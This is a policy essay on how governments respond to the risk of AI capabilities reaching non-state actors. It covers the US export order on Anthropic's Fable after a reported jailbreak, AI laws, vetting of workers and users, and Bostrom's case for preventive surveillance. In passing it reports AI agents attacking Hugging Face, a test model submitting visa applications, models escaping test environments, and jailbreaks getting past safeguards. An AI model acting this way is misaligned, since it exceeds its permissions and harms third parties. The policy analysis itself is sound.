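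It is less clear which danger the government had in mind. Reddie says officials feared that "bad actors" would use the jailbreak for cyberattacks, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gives much the same account. But HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a reposted news article, says the letter's legal basis was a regulation about a different danger, that technology might reach a foreign country's military intelligence. Members of Congress had the same understanding. Kessler spoke more generally of "the risks of the dissemination of the model." He denied that the order was based on a phone call but would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy.

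When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In export control, diversion means that goods reach someone other than the approved recipient. This is very close to what leakage means for AI, though the unapproved recipient could be a spy agency as easily as a gang.

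The order was badly designed for stopping criminals. As written, it allowed an American hacker to keep using Fable but barred a French hospital and some of the engineers who maintained the safeguards. Officials may still have feared criminals, but the tool they had ready was export law, which restricts access by nationality.

The evidence for the danger was also thin, at least by the company's account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged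 Lutnick to lift the order, HEAL Security reports. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the flaw down, but Kessler gave the committee no technical evidence to counter its account.

A quarrel between Anthropic and the administration makes the motive harder to judge. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge later paused the designation. This hostility may explain some of the haste in June. But CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, so hostility to one company cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI complied. Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

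On 26 June, the US Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American companies and agencies. Four days later it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic began to restore Fable to the public on 1 July but offered Mythos only to vetted American organisations. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither the department nor Anthropic explained what technical changes had led to the reversal.

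By then, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had skipped a public notice process that the law may require. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted. The last question is probably the most awkward for a containment policy, because cutting off one company's customers achieves little if they can download an equivalent model.

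Reddie makes the more basic objection that export law governs things that cross borders, but Fable's weights never left the United States. So the government had to treat a foreigner's use of a model on an American server as an export. Reddie expects governments to focus less on who possesses a model and more on who may use it and for what, which would make the companies responsible for monitoring their users.

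### Binding laws on models

Of the four governments considered here, the European Union has the broadest legal powers over models, which it gained through its AI Act of 2024 rather than export law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The developer has to test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

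American states have passed narrower laws. Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't require them to get a licence.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
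| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, which gives it a reason to take the Commission seriously. A $1 million fine would be less than half an hour's revenue for a company of that size.

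Leakage is one of several reasons for these laws. The AI Act's preamble lists "accidental model leakage" and theft among the risks developers should consider when they secure a model. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for developers to plan for attacks by non-state groups and disloyal insiders, but it exempts a model from the security measures if a more capable one is already free to download. California requires large developers to describe how they prevent the unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights. The same laws also deal with accidents, loss of control and, in Europe, discrimination and threats to elections, so they would probably exist even if every model's weights were secure.

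China has regulated AI mainly to control what people can read and say. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values", and providers whose public AI services can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order changes or suspend a service. An official but non-binding framework from September 2025 mentions leakage, warning that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At about the same time, the government was encouraging companies to publish open models, so it evidently did not rank this danger above the commercial and diplomatic benefits.

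Britain has no law specific to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies and can't compel anyone to hand over a model, so it relies on expertise and publicity for influence. Such access can lapse, and thezvi noted in autumn 2026 that the institute had regained it. The institute takes leakage seriously, as its stated concerns include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The government's Crime and Policing Bill was tougher on one small class of software, proposing up to five years in prison for merely possessing an AI tool designed to make sexual images of children.

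### Bills before Congress

A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which the company had given to a few congressional offices, leaked in September 2026. Its main provision would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. The bill would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and would require companies to report when a model breaks out of a test environment and reaches outside systems. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in comments that thezvi reproduced and criticised.

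Cimino compared the procedure to the one for urgent dangers in workplaces and wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard, because a power to stop a model could be abused. Thezvi replied that a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible, so he would let the government take the model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He thought the draft's thresholds, which come from California law, were far too high. He argued that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have met them, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage.

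Cimino and thezvi disagree less than it seems, since both want a formal power that a company can challenge. The Fable episode supports Cimino's concern about abuse, because a court would probably have refused to block the model if Anthropic described the evidence accurately. It also supports thezvi's concern about speed, because Commerce acted within hours or days of hearing about a flaw that might have been serious. The draft would not settle the matter. Cimino said it leaves the government's export controls in place, so Commerce could still use them to act faster and without a judge.

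The draft would also override some state laws, as would a bipartisan discussion draft that Pillsbury (2026) describes. Anthropic's draft might therefore weaken California's control over AI while strengthening the federal government's. Cimino said the company would revise the part on state laws to clarify that states keep an important role.

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, reportedly go much further, with a threshold based on computing power and a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. Congress has passed neither. According to thezvi, eight states have asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. They also want a halt to models that can improve themselves until the company can ensure that these models will share human values. This second request is about the models themselves rather than who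 might obtain them.

### The people who build the models

Governments can prosecute someone who takes AI secrets, but they have done much less to vet AI workers in advance than they did for nuclear workers. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, faced up to 15 years in prison for each count of economic espionage and up to ten for each count of stealing trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. An employee who sold the same files to a criminal gang would face only the trade secrets charge.

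Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The Fable letter used this rule, known as a "deemed export", to shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. Britain vets foreign students and researchers in some sensitive subjects, including artificial intelligence, before they can get a visa, to keep them from helping foreign weapons programmes. The government can refuse them clearance without charging them with anything.

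China has relied on less formal pressure. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they revealed secrets or the Americans detained them. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. No published law sets out these limits or penalties for ignoring them, so it is unclear how many people they affect. The limits evidently stem from rivalry with the United States.

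Companies do most of the other vetting. Thezvi reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a listening device and wondered how many more spies there were. Such an incident could easily lead to calls for official background checks, but it is not evidence about criminals or terrorists unless someone establishes who was listening.

The most intrusive measures have only been proposed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research, including polygraph tests, search warrants, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and stings in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that some of these mechanisms might turn out to be undesirable, and that scientists have not established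 that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

Such a ban would require watching people, because monitoring chips alone could miss some of the research. Scher cites a finding that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and he knows of no way to detect every cluster that small. But he estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so governments could in principle monitor them individually. The plan resembles the vetting of plutonium workers, but its main purpose is to prevent anyone, including governments, from building a superintelligence too early. Leakage is a secondary concern, though Scher's third category of likely violators is "rogue academics" and others with few resources.

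### The people who use them

China has the strictest rules for users. Since January 2023, services that generate realistic synthetic media have had to verify their users' real identities. If a provider discovers someone using its service to break the law, the 2023 rules on generative AI also require it to restrict or cut off that person, keep the records and inform the authorities. These rules target non-state actors, but the provider's duty covers all illegal activity, which in China includes a good deal of political speech.

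In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The proposal grew out of a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. It is therefore one of the few measures explicitly intended from the start to address misuse by people outside a government's control, although it also targeted state hackers. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

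Other politicians have tried to close the same gap through export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled chips through the cloud. Its sponsors mainly had Chinese companies in mind.

Companies have introduced identity checks for advanced hacking functions. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let security professionals prove who they are and get fewer refusals. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and says this has been costly because customers dislike it. No law required either company to do this. The Fable export order did not require identity checks either, but it gave every developer a reason to learn its customers' nationality, since a company that could tell Americans from foreigners might have kept half its business running. Greenberg Traurig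 advised other businesses to work out which of their staff were foreign nationals with access to the models, directly or through other software.

Duties to report users to the police remain limited in Western countries. American federal law requires online services to report sexual images of children that they discover. They may also report an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but they do not have to. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies that host other people's content to inform the police if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

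The case that did most to change practice followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It emerged that OpenAI had closed the suspect's account months earlier without telling the police. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and the company said it would refer more cases to the police. The case was unrelated to leakage, because the concern was that a disturbed person's conversations might have given warning of a shooting, and such a person needs no dangerous capability from the model.

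### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits but cannot be enforced in court. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The name follows an order he had just signed, which told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, alongside officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

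The Super Intelligence Force has less power than its name and chairman suggest. It has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it is also to look for ways agencies can respond better to incidents using their existing powers. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

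Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but announced no penalty for it. The first case they took up concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and did not involve a leak.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The founding memorandum mentions misuse by foreign states, "transnational criminal organizations" and fraudsters, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In a press release reported by Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that "bad actors at home or abroad" would not manipulate the technology.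 No other American body comes as close to naming leakage to non-state actors as its purpose. Under the memorandum, the task force can coordinate investigations, recommend priorities and ask prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges. The memorandum creates no new offence and gives agents no new powers to search or eavesdrop. The task force is also to advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

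### How much of this comes from fear of leakage

The Fable order is the best evidence that fear of leakage leads governments to use more power. Officials heard that hackers might get past a model's safeguards, and within three days of the model's release they had made it unavailable to everyone. But they used a 2018 law and lifted the order after 18 days, so the case does not yet show Higgs's ratchet, in which governments keep their new powers after a crisis ends.

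The episode left a threat hanging over other developers. Asked at the July hearing what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If a company that declines a review risks losing its foreign customers, the review is less voluntary than the June order makes it sound. Governments can extend their power this way without any new law, and the extension is hard to measure because much of it consists of letters and requests that the public never sees. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained about this use of private letters.

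Most of the other measures arose from concerns other than leakage. Rivalry with China explains the chip controls and most of the restrictions on people. Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with public order. European and state laws treat theft and misuse as two of many dangers. Leakage was more prominent in the American cloud rule and the June order, but the cloud rule never took effect and the order is optional.

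October's wave of cyberattacks, which many specialists blamed on freely available AI agents, is a harder test of the claim. If fear of non-state attackers reliably expanded state power, the attacks would probably have led to binding rules, or at least to an attempt by the White House to introduce them. The Justice Department wrote its memorandum on 13 October, before the worst of the attacks, and Trump still opposes any binding regulation. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". So far, this administration has feared losing to China more than it has feared what criminals might do. But only two months have passed, and Congress took about a year after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act.

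The elections of November 2026 made a federal law more likely. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Wiblin thinks measures to stop China from smuggling chips and stealing model weights could already attract such majorities.

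He also names the two events that did most to persuade members of Congress to act, neither of which involved a leak. One was the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI still possessed. The other was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

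## Whether the risk of leakage justifies preventive policing

Western governments have taken few new powers over the people who might misuse AI. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument that they may need many more. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, asks when a state would need preventive policing, meaning watching people closely enough to stop a crime before they can carry it out. He writes about dangerous technology in general and discusses AI mostly as a surveillance tool.

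### The easy bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb had turned out to need only a battery, some metal and a piece of glass, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists the reason to persuade them to stop publishing. If the government had banned nuclear research, the physicists it dismissed would have tried to guess why, and foreign scientists would have made the same discovery anyway. The police could not have collected all the glass either. Some people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. In the better of Bostrom's two outcomes, people abandon the cities and governments survive by using informers, house raids and constant monitoring.

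His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If technology keeps developing, somebody may find a way for one person or a small group to cause enormous destruction with things that are easy to get.
2. Some of the people who could use it would do so, even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide.
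3. No government can reliably stop such people in time, and no world body can make every government try.
4. Secrecy, bans on materials, threats of punishment and attempts to change people's motives would not stop enough of them.
5. Only extremely effective preventive policing, backed by strong global governance, could therefore protect civilisation against discoveries of this kind in general.

Bostrom calls today's combination of limited policing, limited global governance and varied motives the "semi-anarchic default condition". He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

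It may seem easier to reduce the number of people who want to destroy. Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. It might take one or several thousand. Halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If it is equally likely to fall within any tenfold step of a range covering *k* such steps, the chance of this is

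log₁₀(2) / *k* ≈ 0.30 / *k*,

which is 10% for three steps and 5% for six.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. Every country would have to take part if a single pathogen could kill billions, so he compares a state that refused, even to protect its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

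Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the danger as one reason for more surveillance and leaves it to others to weigh that reason against the risk of tyranny and other drawbacks. The policing he describes would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of biotechnology equipment.

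### What the police would have to achieve

Suppose that eight groups a year independently try to use such a technology, and that each succeeds unless the police stop it. If the police stop a share *s* of attempts, the yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − *s*⁸. Keeping this below 1% requires

*s* > 0.99^(1/8) ≈ 0.9987.

The police must therefore stop about 99.87% of attempts, or all but one in 800. If they stopped only 99%, the chance of disaster would be 7.7% each year and more than 50% over nine years.

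They also have to find the plotters. Take an AI service with ten million users, of whom eight are plotters, slightly below Bostrom's one in a million. A monitoring program flags all eight, but over the year it also wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so the probability that a flagged user is a plotter is

8 / (8 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%.

Bostrom expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed, but arresting everyone this program flagged would mean locking up 1,250 innocent people for every real plotter.

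Suppose human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users but also 5% of the plotters. The false alarms fall to about 100, while the chance of missing at least one of the eight plotters rises to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Such a system has to catch almost every plotter while leaving millions of other people alone. Better software could do both more reliably, but plotters would also learn to avoid it, most simply by running a leaked model on their own machines.

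### Whether AI is dangerous enough

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on stronger governance. Developments in AI have not settled the question. The cyberattacks of 2026 were expensive and frightening, but they fell far short of Bostrom's definition of devastation, and Bostrom regards hacking as far less destructive than nuclear attack.

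Biology could be different because a single success might do so much harm. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive in a world where this was possible. The other produces a pathogen that can kill billions with a single release, and he thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years in that world. AI might eventually make the second project feasible, but the best laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

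Bostrom argues that waiting for proof could leave too little time to act, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might be used within hours or days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping most of it switched off. But the same argument could justify surveillance even where there is no real threat, since someone can always imagine a technology that would give no warning. Bostrom accepts that the case for surveillance is only about as strong as his hypothesis is probable, and nobody has a good estimate of that probability.

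Bostrom takes continued technological development as given, but for frontier AI, a small number of companies still decide what to train. He thinks trying to stop research altogether is hopeless and would be disastrous if it succeeded, but he supports delaying particular dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. For example, a developer might reduce the danger by leaving detailed virology out of a model's training, without anyone watching the model's users.

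### Denial or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience over denial, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them. They think that trying to stop AI from spreading would require severe restrictions and unusually close international cooperation, and would probably fail. Restrictions would also leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so one shared flaw could affect everyone.

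They add that an AI model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email might come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the text alone may not reveal which. An email provider can see who is sending the message, how many others like it are going out and where its links lead. The provider's defences work whether the fraudster used a closed model, a leaked one or no AI at all.

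Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that delaying the spread of an AI capability is useful, but wants governments to use the time to find out what the capability can do and prepare for its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls this lead time an "adaptation buffer". She argues that as costs fall, trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing.

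In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, put more weight on denying rogue actors the means of mass destruction. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and companies to protect their models' weights and build in safeguards. The paper also recommends strengthening defences, so it disagrees with Toner mainly about how long governments can and should keep a capability scarce.

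Denial has its best case in biology, because vaccines take so much longer than software patches. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine in December. An international coalition has since set a target of 100 days for a new vaccine. Even this could be too slow. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every week, it reaches

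100 × 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 million

after 14 weeks, or 98 days, and most people would still be waiting for a dose. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine testing of sewage would help against pathogens nobody has seen before, but fitting out a country's buildings takes years.

Resilience also makes the policing problem easier. If an attempt that the police miss succeeds with probability *q*, they need to stop a share of only

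*s* = 1 − (1 − 0.99^(1/8)) / *q*

to keep the yearly risk at 1%. For eight attempts a year this gives:

| Chance that a missed attempt succeeds | Share of attempts the police must stop |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.87% |
| 10% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 87.4% |

A society that can defeat 99 out of 100 attacks still has to catch most attackers, but it no longer needs near-perfect policing. This is a strong reason to invest in defence even if Bostrom is right about the danger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes a similar position on the risks of automated AI research. It recommends technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption, partly because these would be worth having even if the feared harms never occurred.

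### Power in few hands

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that both denial and policing give somebody power. If AI becomes as powerful as those who want to restrict it believe, he argued, the few companies and governments allowed to use it would gain enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* adds that if regulators held back several generations of models, the public could not adapt gradually, and releasing them all at once would cause chaos.

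In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticizes a more specific plan. The blogger Scott Alexander hopes that the more safety-minded companies will get ahead of the others, pause together before AI becomes too dangerous and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is much the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both, people who are sure of their own good intentions hurry to obtain something they would fear anyone else having. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, though he claims only medium confidence in any of his views on AI.

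Buterin's objection is strong against a company that wants to hold a dangerous capability alone, but weaker against restraint that applies to everybody. A rule that nobody may build a pathogen-designing model, including governments and the leading laboratories, would pass his test. Releasing such a model openly would not equalise power, because a single murderer could use it to impose his will on millions of people who had the same model but no wish to use it.

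A surveillance system raises a similar problem, because a tyrant could use it as effectively as a decent government could. Bostrom admits that building one in advance and leaving it switched off would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. This is possible, but the careful system would also give a later government cameras, databases and trained staff that it would otherwise have to create, and panicked officials could remove its safeguards.

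American experience gives some reason for concern. In testimony to Congress, Hamadanchy describes a network of licence-plate readers that the Department of Homeland Security runs far beyond the border, recording the daily movements of millions of Americans. The records can show where people worship, receive medical care or attend political meetings.

AI companies can refuse to help governments. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to sign a contract without a promise that its technology would not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael objected that the military had come to depend on a supplier that wanted to impose its own policies. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, but a supplier that can refuse is a check on government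 power. The article favours relying on models designed to respect liberty, because officials may break their promises. Such a design would restrain a government only as long as the government could not obtain the weights and train the model to stop refusing.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to tighten their control of AI whatever critics say, because states have repeatedly absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. He wants security measures that distribute some of the resulting power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes one way to limit that power, a review agency set up by law. The agency would test dangerous models and have emergency remedies milder than a total shutdown, with safeguards against capture by industry. Rasser answers fears of capture by pointing to the suspension of Fable, which Amazon's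 private claims about the model helped bring about. A public agency could also go wrong, but it would at least have to work under published rules.

### Watching a few people or many

How intrusive controls must be depends largely on how many people hold the capability. While only a few companies hold it, a government can inspect their security, vet key employees and require them to watch for misuse of their services. A monitor that raises 10,000 false alarms among ten million users would raise only 20 among 20,000 employees. Employees also know about the checks when they take the job, and can work elsewhere if they object. Large computing centres also have few owners, and these are companies that a government can locate and whose licences it can revoke.

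Once a company offers the capability to the public, it has to monitor many more people, although it can do so on its own machines. It can limit identity checks to customers who want the most dangerous functions. If the weights leak, the company can no longer monitor people who run their own copies. The government may still be able to monitor those who rent servers, but when the model runs on a home computer, it has hardly anywhere to look except inside people's homes and devices. Falling costs have the same effect even without a leak, because more groups can afford to train an equivalent model.

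This makes controls on developers more attractive to anyone who dislikes mass surveillance. Guarding fifty computing centres threatens liberty much less than monitoring fifty million laptops. Toner's warning still applies, because a government that insists on containing the capability after it has become cheap will end up policing the laptops. Controls on developers make sense while they delay the spread, but they cannot permanently replace defences.

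Some dangerous projects also need things that AI can't supply. A plotter with a model that can design a virus still needs DNA, laboratory equipment and somewhere to work. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched suppliers could make DNA to order, so that fewer laboratories would need machines of their own. Suppliers can compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying, which affects far fewer people than reading everyone's conversations with a chatbot. Screening would miss plotters who can make the DNA themselves, and it would do nothing against hackers, who need only a computer. But the case for policing hackers is weaker, because software is easier to defend.

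### Limits on surveillance

To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have good reason to suspect a particular person or place. A probability of 0.08% is far too low, so police would need other evidence before they could search a user whom the monitor had flagged. A warrant requirement would protect most of the 10,000 innocent people from that search, but the program would already have examined all ten million users without suspecting any of them beforehand. In the United States, the constitutional rules on searches mainly restrict the government, so a company can usually scan its own service and volunteer what it finds.

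Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a useful test of these limits. Congress passed it in 2008, with foreign terrorists prominently in mind, to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners, and officials can later search the collected messages for an American's name. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the government does not call this mass domestic surveillance, because Americans are not the targets. So a ban on "domestic mass surveillance" could still let officials use AI to analyze a very large number of Americans' messages.

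A coalition of civil-liberties groups says that officials have used Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* The groups want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Intelligence officials reply that they often can't tell whether a warrant is justified until they search. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* describes a bill that offers a sensible compromise: officials could check whether a person appears in the database but would need a warrant to read the messages. AI services could use a similar system, in which software raises an alert and a judge decides whether anyone may read the conversation.

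An expiry date forces a legislature to decide again whether to keep a power. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after the Senate refused to take up a House bill extending it to 2029. Surveillance continued because, as Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* explains, a court had approved a year's collection in March, and the law kept that approval valid even after Section 702 expired. Collection could continue until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

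The lapse gave reformers some leverage because Jim Himes, the incoming chair of the House Intelligence Committee, expected a "very different" law if Congress waited until 2027. But Senator Mark Warner wanted to attach renewal to a larger bill, which would deny Congress a separate vote on warrants. An expiry date would have more force if collection had to stop that day and renewal required a separate vote.

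Emergency powers need limits written in advance. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* recommends requiring objective, verifiable findings before a governor declares an AI emergency, and limiting the scope and duration of the governor's powers by law. After Covid-19, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, but the governor had already used the powers by then. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to start restricting the president's powers too. A short time limit would suit a sudden outbreak or cyberattack, but it fits Bostrom's case badly because a discovery that anyone can use stays dangerous, and renewals would soon become routine.

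An independent auditor can check whether officials or companies follow the rules between votes. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell about 95%, from more than 119,000 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, while an internal office was auditing its agents' work. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access* credits the office with the drop, though it wrongly describes all the searches as improper. The figures suggest that auditing can make officials more careful, but they do not show how many searches broke the rules, and other changes may have contributed. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed the office in May 2025, which is good evidence that the people being audited should not be able to abolish the auditor.

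According to a Cato Institute analysis, AI could combine many searches that each look harmless into a detailed file on one person, and an auditor who checks searches one at a time would miss it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that AI companies can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Such audits are most practical for a few developers, whose training runs and security an auditor can inspect. Auditing every police force's use of AI against millions of people would be far harder.

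Other safeguards limit what a check reveals. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties have to agree before the surveillance system works, and each official sees only what the task requires. Cryptographers already know how to enforce the first condition. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key *K* among several holders. To require any three out of five, the designer picks random numbers *a* and *b* and gives each holder a different point on the curve

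*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*².

Three points determine the curve and so reveal the key *K*, which is the curve's value at *x* = 0. Two points are not enough, because for every possible key there is a different curve that passes through them. In practice the designer uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which ensures that two holders together learn nothing about the key.

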